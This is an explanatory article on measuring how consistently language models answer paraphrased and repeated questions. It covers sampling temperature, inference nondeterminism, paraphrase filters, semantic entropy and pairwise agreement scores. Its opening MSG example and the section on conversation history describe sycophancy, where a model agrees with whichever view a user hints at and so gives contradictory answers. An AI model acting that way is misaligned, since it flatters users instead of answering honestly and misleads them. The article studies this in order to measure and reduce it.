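# Consistency of language model answers under paraphrase and follow-up, and how it differs from accuracy

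## What it means to ask a model the same question twice

A language model, the kind of program that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, answers a question by continuing the text piece by piece. A model is consistent if its answers agree when the questions ought to get the same answer. A reader can check this without an answer key, because two answers that contradict each other cannot both be right, even if the reader doesn't know which is wrong.

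In *Position*, a paper in favour of training models for consistency, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give a schematic example about monosodium glutamate (MSG). One user says that MSG is safe and just adds flavour, and looks for confirmation. The model replies that yes, MSG is totally safe. Another user suggests that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees again, advising against eating too much of it. Each reply reads well on its own. The contradiction is visible only when someone compares them, which rarely happens because the two users never meet.

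Pres and colleagues also sketch a better pair of replies. The first user hears yes, with a caution about eating too much, and the second hears that research shows MSG is safe. These replies begin differently and stress different things, but they agree on the substance, unlike the earlier two that both began with "yes". Consistency therefore has to be defined by the meaning of the questions and answers rather than their wording.

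### Sampling noise, wording and conversation history

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. For each position in the answer the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column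 gives the sum of the squared probabilities in each row, which is the chance that two separate runs draw the same token.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs on the same prompt pick the same token less than half the time. Often the difference is harmless, and the sentence reaches the same conclusion in different words. But every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can lead to a different answer. This variation between answers to the same prompt is called sampling noise.

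Operators who want repeatable answers set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, a procedure called greedy decoding. This should remove the noise, but commercial interfaces still return different text, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000 again, and adding a second 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but also rounds, and the order in which it adds depends on how many requests it is processing together in one batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), the same prompt can therefore yield one text alone and another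 inside a batch when two tokens have nearly equal scores and a difference in the last digit reverses their order. Batch size varies with server load, and the Thinking Machines text, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, identifies this as the primary reason for the variation.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as another cause of varying output. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early step can change all the later ones. Engineers can force repeatable output, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows inference by about 34% on average. Providers may also replace the model behind a product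 name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, so a user who repeats a question a month later may be asking a different model.

Wording is a separate source of variation. A reworded question is a different string of tokens, so the model computes different scores from the first word of the answer onwards. Two strings with the same meaning lead to the same probabilities only if training has produced that result, because nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees it.

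Conversation history also changes the input. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the text a model receives at each turn can include the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions and any documents the system has looked up, as well as the latest question. A user who repeats a question word for word at the third turn is therefore giving the model a different input than at the first. Any follow-up, meaning a later turn that repeats the question, leads the model, or doubts or disputes its answer, changes the input in this way. A hint about what the user hopes to hear changes it too, and the tendency to bend towards such hints is called sycophancy.

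To study one of these sources, an experimenter has to hold the others constant. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish studies that reword the input from studies that sample many outputs for one input. They warn that sampling at a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because the model then produces unlikely tokens more often.

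### Consistency as a relation

Pres and colleagues define consistency with two relations. R holds, or fails to hold, between questions; S holds, or fails to hold, between answers. The rule is that if two questions stand in relation R, their answers should stand in relation S. Their score for a pair of questions and answers is

φ = 1[R → S] − 1

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The score is therefore 0 when the model keeps the rule and −1 when it breaks it. If R does not hold, the "if … then" condition is true automatically, and unrelated questions cost nothing. Filling in R and S for particular cases gives the following.

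| Questions | R | S | Answers | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is MSG safe to eat?" / "Can people eat MSG safely?" | same meaning | same answer | yes / yes | 0 |
| | | | yes / no | −1 |
| "Is MSG safe to eat?" / "Is MSG unsafe to eat?" | one negates the other | opposite answers | yes / no | 0 |
| | | | yes / yes | −1 |
| "Is MSG safe to eat?" / "Is Oslo in Norway?" | neither | none required | any | 0 |

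Pres and colleagues require a model to give opposite verdicts on statements that contradict each other. In their example, a model that has just learned, as a new fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then call it false that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. This works because training has fixed the first statement as true, but the rule is too strong in general because two contradictory statements can both be false. A model that calls both "Everest is in France" and "Everest is in Brazil" false is right about both, yet it would score −1. A consistent model must give opposite answers only when one question is the strict negation of the other, so that exactly one of them has the answer yes.

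Because answers vary from draw to draw, φ must be averaged over many draws, and this average reflects both the change of wording and sampling noise. Suppose a model answers "safe" in 90% of draws under one wording and in 60% under a paraphrase. One draw from each will agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and disagree 42% of the time, for an average score of −0.42. Two draws under the first wording disagree 18% of the time, and two under the second disagree 48% of the time, for an average of 33%. Sampling noise therefore accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points and the change of wording for only 9. A study that reports the 42% without the 33% makes the effect of wording look much larger than it is.

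Greedy decoding avoids this mixture but introduces another distortion. If the answer depends on a single token, the model above would answer "safe" under both wordings and look perfectly consistent. A different model whose probability of "safe" falls from 51% to 49% would look perfectly inconsistent, even though its probabilities barely changed.

### When two questions are equivalent

The difficult part of the formula is R. Two questions are equivalent when they ask for the same information, so that a correct answer to one is also a correct answer to the other. A difference between two questions justifies a different answer if it changes which answers are correct. This is easy to judge for many pairs of questions, but not for all.

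One way to ask a model the same question twice is to replace a word with a synonym. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two unfinished sentences, "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that completes the first with NBC and the second with ABC has contradicted itself, since the change of verb doesn't justify the different answers. The two phrasings aren't strictly equivalent, because a series can premiere at a festival before any network airs it. Elazar and colleagues call such pairs quasi-paraphrases, a term from the linguists Bhagat and Hovy for phrasings that mean the same for practical purposes, if not by strict logic.

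Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two questions are equivalent. "Does tea contain more caffeine than coffee?" and "Does tea contain less caffeine than coffee?" differ by only one word, far less than many true paraphrases do. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, but one that answers no to both may be right if the two drinks contain the same amount. Because of that possibility, the questions are not exact negations of each other either.

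A loaded question such as "Why is MSG harmful?" assumes the harm and asks for the reason. "Is MSG harmful?" asks for different information, so the two answers need not match, but they must be compatible. A model is inconsistent if it denies the harm when asked directly and then lists mechanisms of harm when asked why. The correct reply to the loaded question rejects its premise.

If a child and a doctor each ask how aspirin relieves pain, the answers may differ in vocabulary and length, since only the doctor can use a reply about enzymes, but the facts must not differ. If each asks "How much aspirin may I take?", the word "I" refers to a different person and the correct dose changes, so they have asked different questions in identical words. Pres and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want answers to stay the same across users' backgrounds when the background is irrelevant to the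 task, and they let style vary with an attribute such as "terse" or "detailed" when the user has made it explicit. They allow more variation on matters of value. When the principles of two groups prescribe different responses, the answer may follow the principles the user has supplied, but in their view a system should not infer these from protected attributes such as race.

Users with different beliefs about MSG should get the same substantive answer, because what a person believes about a food additive does not change its effects on the body. Those beliefs may justify a change of tone and perhaps an extra sentence of explanation. But facts that users report about themselves, such as an allergy or a pregnancy, can change the right advice.

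Translating a factual question, such as one about the date of a battle, should not change the answer. Some questions do change in translation, because a term has no exact counterpart or because the language hints at a place. Someone who asks in Finnish for "the tax deadline" probably means the Finnish one. But models have also been inconsistent when translation did not change the question. Novikova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models gave different facts and different medical advice in different languages. Models can also be inconsistent across paraphrases within a single language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that two multilingual models of that period were about as consistent as an English-only model on English paraphrases and considerably less consistent in other languages.

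Some questions have more than one right answer, and for these S needs adjusting rather than R. A model asked in two different wordings to name a country that borders Greece may answer Albania once and Bulgaria once, and both are correct. It can also give a person's birthplace as a city in one answer and as the country containing that city in another without contradicting itself. Elazar and colleagues accept such city and country answers as compatible, and they leave relations such as "shares a border with" out of their consistency measure. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised their test, keeps the same restriction. This makes the results cleaner but limits them to questions with a single short answer, which are a small part of what people ask.

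### How researchers check a paraphrase

Consistency tests need thousands of paraphrases, which researchers now generate with language models. These paraphrases can introduce meaning drift, where the rewording no longer asks quite the same thing. For example, the original question might ask in what year Marie Curie first won a Nobel Prize, and the paraphrase might drop "first". A model that answers 1903 to one and 1911 to the other is correct both times, because she won in both years, but the test records a contradiction. Drift distorts the scores of better models more, because their answers are more likely to reflect the change in wording.

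*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that answers often change with the wording even where overall accuracy barely moves, and it gives an unusually full account of its checks. The questions came from four public test sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for factual questions and GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematical problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question. Some followed a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses, and others changed the tone, for example to formal or casual. Each rewording then had to pass three filters.

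1. Lexical overlap. The researchers counted the words that the two versions share and divided by the length of the shorter one. They kept a rewording only if the result was below 0.8. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital city of Australia?" share six words out of seven, or 0.86, and so would fail as too similar to be a useful test.
2. A model as judge. GPT-4.1-mini received both versions and had to reply with a bare yes or no on whether they have the same intent and meaning, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other. A loaded version of a neutral question ought to fail here.
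3. Entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A smaller model that specialises in such judgements scored whether the original entails the rewording and whether the rewording entails the original, and both scores had to reach 0.75. The second direction matters because a more specific text usually entails a vaguer one, as in the Curie example, and a one-way check would let the vaguer one through. Strictly, entailment holds between statements, so for questions the score is only a stand-in.

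Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Their judgments matched the automatic filters' results for 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA.

Those figures are high for single pairs, but a whole set is more likely to contain a drifted paraphrase, and each GSM8K question came with more than eight paraphrases on average. If every disagreement marked a drifted paraphrase, and paraphrases drifted independently, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one (1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 0.47). That is a pessimistic bound, and many drifted questions still have the same answer. Still, a measure that requires agreement across every wording is more exposed to drift than one that uses the most common answer.

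The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it could have missed its own errors. Faghih and colleagues tested for this on GSM8K by requiring a second, stronger judge, GPT-5, to agree. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%, and the overall pattern of results did not change, but the effect varied by model. For GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differed from the most common answer across all wordings stayed near 12.7%. That share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The stricter filter therefore removed a third to a half of the small inconsistency measured in these two stronger models, though part of the fall may be due to having fewer paraphrases per question rather than cleaner ones.

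The team used deterministic decoding throughout to avoid sampling noise. This may not remove all noise for the models they ran through commercial interfaces, because batch effects can change answers even at temperature zero. Sending the identical question several times would show how much noise remains.

### Earlier work

Researchers studied consistency before chatbots were widely used. Elazar and colleagues trace the work on consistency in question answering to a 2019 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which automatically generated related questions for systems that answer questions about images and short texts. It found most of the systems inconsistent. The same year, Gan and Ng rephrased the questions in a popular reading test and saw accuracy drop substantially. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues published a general method for testing language software. It included the invariance test, which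 checks that the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter.

A 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to facts that models learn in training. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence rather than hold a conversation. The team wrote and collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network first aired a series, and named the collection ParaRel. Graduate students who compared a sample of the patterns agreed in 95.5% of cases that they were paraphrases. The researchers then inserted thousands of names into the patterns and counted, over all pairs of patterns for a relation, how often the model filled the blank with the same word. This measure is strict. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, so if one answer differs from the other seven, seven pairs disagree and the score falls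 to 75%.

The most consistent model, BERT-large, reached 61.1%, and the least consistent 49.8%, with wide differences between relations. The test was lenient, because the models had to choose from a fixed list of plausible answers for each relation. BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one pattern (65.2%) than on facts that it never got right (48.1%), an early sign that knowledge and consistency are related but distinct. A baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation scored 100%. These models are now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the percentages. Later studies still build sets of paraphrases and compare the answers pair by pair, but the models now answer in free text instead of filling in a blank.

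### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Research on large language models uses the term "self-consistency" in several senses. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used it for a technique that samples many answers to one prompt and keeps the most common. "Majority voting over samples" is a clearer name for this technique. Pres and colleagues use the term in a newer sense, to mean the coherence of a model's behaviour across related inputs, which need not be paraphrases. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), the related inputs are a question about the model's own rules and a request to which those rules apply. A model is inconsistent in this sense if it states a rule against some kind of request and then complies with such a request. Training can repair the mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the stated rule. Novikova and colleagues record further uses, including agreement between a model's reasoning and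 its final answer.

A system that uses self-consistency in Wang's sense can become less self-consistent in the sense of Pres and colleagues. Majority voting reduces sampling noise on one prompt but does not reduce the effect of wording. If a model answers "safe" in 90% of draws under one wording and 40% under another, and "harmful" otherwise, single draws from the two wordings agree 42% of the time. With enough votes, the majority answer is almost always "safe" under the first wording and "harmful" under the second, so agreement falls towards zero.

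## When two open-ended answers agree

A program can reliably check whether two multiple-choice answers agree by comparing their letters, because the options exclude each other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that differently worded free-text answers don't necessarily exclude each other. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, but they mean the same thing as answers to one question.

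Counting shared words works only a little better than requiring identical ones. In an example from *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), a user asks how many doctor's appointments they had in March, and the answer key has "2". The model replies that there were two doctors, a dentist called Tom and a dermatologist called Mike. The reply is right, but it scores 7.7 out of 100 on a common word-overlap measure. Two of a model's own answers can also agree while sharing few words. Overlap can also be high when answers conflict. For example, "The berries are safe for dogs" and "The berries are unsafe for dogs" share five of their six words.

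In some studies, two texts count as matching when their overlap passes a cut-off, such as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that the right cut-off may depend on the model and the test, since some models are wordier than others. No cut-off helps when one answer is an acronym and the other is the full name, since the two may share no words.

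### Five standards of agreement

The alternative is to compare the answers' meanings. In the formula of Pres and colleagues, the relation S between answers can be equivalence, entailment, factual consistency or agreement on norms. We can distinguish five standards, starting with the strictest.

1. Same words. The two texts are identical.
2. Entailment in both directions. Everything in each answer follows from the other.
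3. Same main claim. Both give the same reply to the question, whatever else they contain.
4. No contradiction. Nothing in one answer rules out anything in the other.
5. Same practical advice. A reader would do the same thing after reading either.

Suppose a user asks twice, in different words, whether thawed raw chicken can be refrozen. Answer A is: "Yes, if it thawed in the fridge. Freezing doesn't kill bacteria, it only stops them growing. The meat may be a bit drier afterwards. Throw the chicken away if it has been at room temperature for more than two hours." Answer B is: "You can refreeze chicken that thawed in the refrigerator. Freezing kills any bacteria. The meat may lose some moisture. Discard it if it has stood at room temperature for over two hours." The table compares A with B and then with two shortened versions of B.

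| Standard | B in full | B without the bacteria sentence | B without the bacteria sentence or the two-hour warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | no | no | no |
| Entailment in both directions | no | no | no |
| Same main claim | yes | yes | yes |
| No contradiction | no | yes | yes |
| Same practical advice | yes | yes | no |

The full answers contradict each other on what freezing does to bacteria, but a cook would handle the chicken the same way after reading either. Cutting the bacteria sentence from B removes the contradiction, but B still doesn't entail A, because A contains a fact about bacteria that doesn't follow from B. If B's warning about chicken left on the counter is cut too, the answers still don't conflict, but only A tells a cook to throw away chicken that sat out all afternoon.

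The first two tests are therefore the strictest, in that order. Identical answers to the same question entail each other, and answers that entail each other will normally pass the other three tests. Those three are largely independent, so they have no clear order of strictness. A kitchen helpline might care most about whether the advice matches, while a biology teacher would care more about what the answers say about the bacteria.

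Published studies often mix the standards. For a test of medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) had a model group answers that express "the same core clinical idea", such as the same diagnosis, drug, drug class or management plan, whatever their level of detail. Under this rule, an answer that recommends ibuprofen can be grouped with one that recommends naproxen, because both are in the same class of painkillers. That suits a study of whether a model settles on one kind of treatment, but not a pharmacist who needs to know which drug to dispense. *Calibrated?* calls such grouping "inherently underdetermined", since there can be several valid ways to divide the answers.

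### Testing for entailment

Many studies use the second standard because a program can apply it without instructions for each topic. In the procedure of Kuhn and colleagues, the program first joins each answer to the question, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own. DeBERTa, a small language model trained to compare sentences, then labels the relation between the two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. As in the paraphrase check of Faghih and colleagues, the texts count as equivalent only if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the procedure was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about short passages.

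*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) still uses the same kind of classifier and requires a probability of entailment above 0.5 in each direction. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead used a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and two answers and asked whether the first entails the second. They chose this method over DeBERTa because its results matched human ratings well.

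The test can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 several times when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year, 1998, and others the full date, 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the date, so the program put them in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. The difference probably didn't matter for that question, though it would have if the user had asked for the day.

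### From pairs to a score

Once every pair of answers has a verdict, the simplest score is the share of pairs that agree. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, write it as

C = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where n is the number of answers and f is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and so does n(n − 1). If f requires identical words, this is the measure that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021. Raj and colleagues replaced the comparison of words with a test of meaning, so that the formula also works for sentences.

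Suppose a model answers ten paraphrases of a question and the answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The group of six contains 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 agreeing pairs, the group of three contains 3, and the single answer contributes none. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the agreement is 18/45 = 0.40. This is the chance that two answers picked at random from the ten will match. It is lower than the largest group's share of the answers, which is 0.60.

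Another approach is to calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all groups

Here p is the share of answers in a group. For the same ten answers, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.51, 0.3 × 1.20 and 0.1 × 2.30, which add up to about 0.90 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten mean different things.

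Kuhn and colleagues introduced this measure as semantic entropy, to estimate how uncertain a model is. In their version, each group's share is the total probability the model gives to the answers in it. For example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1), and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but merging the two Paris answers gives groups of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues added a version that counts the answers in each group, as in the example of 6, 3 and 1, because GPT-4's provider did not disclose probabilities at the time. The two versions performed similarly at detecting errors, their intended task.

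Entropy and pairwise agreement don't always rank models in the same order, as these examples with ten answers show.

| Group sizes | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

A model that gives seven matching answers and three that match no other answer has higher pairwise agreement than a model that splits evenly between two answers. The evenly split model is more consistent by entropy, because it gives two different answers instead of four. Pairwise agreement is easier to interpret for someone who wants to know whether a second attempt would produce the same answer as the first.

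Calculating entropy also requires separate groups of answers, and a judge's verdicts may not define them clearly. For example, three answers might put a town's population at about 9,000, about 10,000 and about 11,000, and a judge might accept neighbouring figures as the same but not the two extremes. Farquhar and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with only the first member of each existing group, so the result can depend on the order of the answers. If the 9,000 answer comes first, 10,000 joins its group and 11,000 starts a new one, giving an entropy of 0.64. If the 10,000 answer comes first, all three land in one group and the entropy is 0.

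*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids this by linking every pair of answers that the judge accepts and treating each connected chain as one group. The order no longer matters, but a single wrong verdict can distort the result more. In the example of 6, 3 and 1, one false link between the groups of six and three merges them into a group of nine. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.33, and agreement calculated from the groups rises from 0.40 to 0.80. If agreement were calculated by averaging the individual verdicts instead, it would rise only from 18/45 (0.40) to 19/45 (0.42).

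### An early comparison with human judgment

In 2022, Raj and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the consistency of free-text answers to paraphrased questions. They used three automatic methods to generate 8,956 rewordings of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, ranked them with a paraphrase detector, and kept the top six for each question. They then removed by hand any they didn't consider true paraphrases, which left 3,962. They tested four small OPT models on these, and tested GPT-3, a much larger model, on a random sample of 100 questions.

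The team compared several choices of f. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and another test counts shared names, such as those of people and places. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words in each answer. A paraphrase detector judges whether two answers are rewordings of each other, and DeBERTa tests for entailment and contradiction. The same GPT-3 answers, generated with greedy decoding, averaged 19.8 out of 100 for shared names, 30.4 for shared words, 42.5 for entailment, 62.2 for the paraphrase detector and 92.3 for BERTScore. A statement that a model is "62% consistent" therefore means little unless it names the test used.

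Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers to 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent, to show which test came closest to human judgment. They agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with a newer version of GPT-3 and added an entropy measure. They again used three volunteers and 100 questions, and the kappa was 0.9. The table gives the correlation of each test with the human labels.

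| Test | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of meaning groups | not tested | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | not tested |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Shared names | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Higher entropy means less agreement, so the 0.83 presumably leaves out a minus sign. The tests of meaning clearly did better than the tests of wording. But the volunteers were told to call two answers consistent if they were semantically equivalent, which is close to the second standard, entailment in both directions. The results don't show which test would best predict whether two answers lead to the same action.

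BERTScore did fairly well in the table, but its serious weakness is that it can stay high when answers are inconsistent. In 2022 it stayed between 85.6 and 92.3 across all the models and settings, even for a small model whose answers entailed each other only 4.4% of the time. Raj and colleagues explain that it measures similarity, and similar answers can still be inconsistent. Contradiction was also a poor guide. It correlated with the human labels at only −0.28 in 2022, probably because two answers can avoid contradicting each other if they are about different things.

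The entropy measure's lead in 2023 may come from a step before the entropy calculation. The model first wrote a full answer and then reduced it to a few words. Another model, Flan-T5-XL, judged whether the short versions matched, so in effect two answers agreed if they made the same main claim. In one example from the researchers' instructions, the full answer is that watermelon seeds are safe to eat but that too many can upset the stomach, and the short version is "Nothing; they are safe to eat." Two answers that differed only in the warning would therefore become identical.

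The 2023 results also show why entropy figures from different set-ups are hard to compare. The newer GPT-3 model's entropy was 1.4 bits across paraphrases and 1.6 bits across repeated runs at different temperatures, so it seemed less consistent across temperatures. (Bits use logarithms to base 2, and 0.90 nats is about 1.30 bits.) But the paraphrase detector found more agreement across temperatures (82.1%) than across paraphrases (53.9%). The number of answers probably explains the conflict, because more answers raise the maximum possible entropy. Some models reached 3.2 bits across temperatures, which takes at least nine answers, while the paraphrase condition used only four paraphrases per question. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* corrects for this by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers. For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, the result is 0.90 / 2.30 =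 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Raj and colleagues then tested a prompting method, Ask-to-Choose, in which the model picks from a list of its own earlier answers. For the newer GPT-3 model, entailment between answers to paraphrases rose from 35.5% to 84.4%, and the shared-word score rose even more, from 15.6 to 81.3. Part of the rise in the shared-word score probably comes from the procedure, since a model that copies an answer from a list will repeat its wording as well as its meaning. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, however, entailment fell from 13.6% to 9.8%.

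### Newer methods and longer answers

Later studies still group answers by meaning but form the groups differently. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, instead of entailment tests. It joins each answer to its question, embeds the result with a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings near each other, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. The method is meant for short answers, and it may share BERTScore's weakness if a small but decisive difference, such as a "not", barely changes the embedding.

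A test that requires two answers to agree completely will rate a model as less consistent simply because it writes more. If two paragraphs cover the same 20 points and have a 95% chance of matching on each, independently of the others, they match on all 20 only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Judging only the main claim avoids this problem but misses disagreements on the other 19 points.

Researchers break long answers into single claims. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average over its questions. They used questions because generating a sentence again could change its topic, for example from the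 person's family to their profession. *SeSE* (2025) instead tests directly whether each long response entails each claim.

Comparing the two chicken answers claim by claim gives three matches and one conflict, about bacteria. This is more informative than a single verdict because it separates contradictions from omissions. But turning the result into a percentage loses some of this information. The answers match on 75% of their claims, and if both also contained the same six harmless facts about chicken, they would match on 90% despite the same contradiction. The result also depends on how finely the program divides the text and whether a safety warning counts more than a remark about dry meat.

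Judging whether two answers agree requires a separate rule for omissions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares how models handle facts in short questions and in one longer question. Its model judge accepts an answer that contains somewhat more or less than expected, but rejects one that leaves out relevant information. Whether an omission matters depends on the question, so the judge has to decide case by case.

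All of these methods can miss a difference in emphasis. "Nine patients in ten recover fully after this operation" and "One patient in ten does not recover fully after this operation" entail each other, and comparing lists of their claims would show no difference. Yet a patient might agree to the operation after reading one and refuse it after reading the other. Only the standard that two answers agree when they give the same practical advice could catch this, and applying it would mean predicting how people react.

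### Answers that end in a number

Open-ended answers that end in a score or a probability can be compared numerically. Oesterheld, who has studied whether consistency can measure philosophical competence, had models rate written critiques from 0 to 1 and then rate slightly reworded versions of the same critiques. He estimated the difference between a model's average ratings of the two versions by drawing 20 to 40 ratings of each and comparing the sample means.

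Squaring the difference between two sample means exaggerates the inconsistency. Let X be a rating of the original and Y a rating of the rewording, with n independent ratings of each and sample means x̄ and ȳ. The expected value of any squared quantity is the square of its expected value plus its variance. Applied to the difference of the means, this gives

E[(x̄ − ȳ)²] = (E[X] − E[Y])² + Var(x̄ − ȳ)

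The variance of a mean of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n, and the variances of independent quantities add up even when one is subtracted from the other. So

Var(x̄ − ȳ) = (Var(X) + Var(Y)) / n

Even a model with the same true average for both versions will therefore appear inconsistent, because random variation makes the two sample means differ. Subtracting this term removes the bias:

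estimate = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (Var(X) + Var(Y)) / n

The variances can be estimated from the samples if each version has at least two ratings. For example, with means of 0.70 and 0.60, variances of 0.04 each and n = 20, the squared difference is 0.010 and the correction is 0.08 / 20 = 0.004. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.006. Without it, the estimate of inconsistency would be two-thirds larger.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example, where the two wordings got 90% and 60% "safe" answers, the 9 percentage points of disagreement due to wording equal (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

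The estimate can be negative, even though it estimates a squared difference. If the sample means were 0.62 and 0.60, for example, it would be 0.0004 − 0.004 = −0.0036. Negative values should stay in the average over all questions, since replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. Oesterheld squares the distance between the averages because he knows of no unbiased estimate of the distance itself.

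A model that rates every critique 0.5 gets a perfect score for consistency without distinguishing good critiques from bad ones. This was a practical concern for Oesterheld because some of his randomly assembled prompts contained only examples with low ratings, which pushed all the model's ratings down into a narrow range. He therefore divides the estimate by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. If that variance is 0.06, the example gives 0.006 / 0.06 = 0.10. If the ratings are all compressed into a tenth of their former range, both numbers fall by a factor of 100 and the ratio stays the same.

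Oesterheld notes that this solution has a flaw, because a model can also improve its ratio by making its ratings more extreme. Giving many scores of exactly 0 and 1 increases the overall variance but doesn't make it harder to give a critique and its rewording the same score.

### Errors of the judge

For text, every score depends on the judge's verdicts, and Raj and colleagues warn that errors in those verdicts carry over directly into the measured consistency. If a judge is right 93% of the time, both for pairs that agree and for pairs that don't, a perfectly consistent model will score 93%. A model whose answers truly agree in 95% of pairs will score 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 ≈ 89%, so the 5-point difference between the two models shrinks to about 4 points. Novikova and colleagues recommend human evaluation when automatic scores are high, which is where this problem is most serious.

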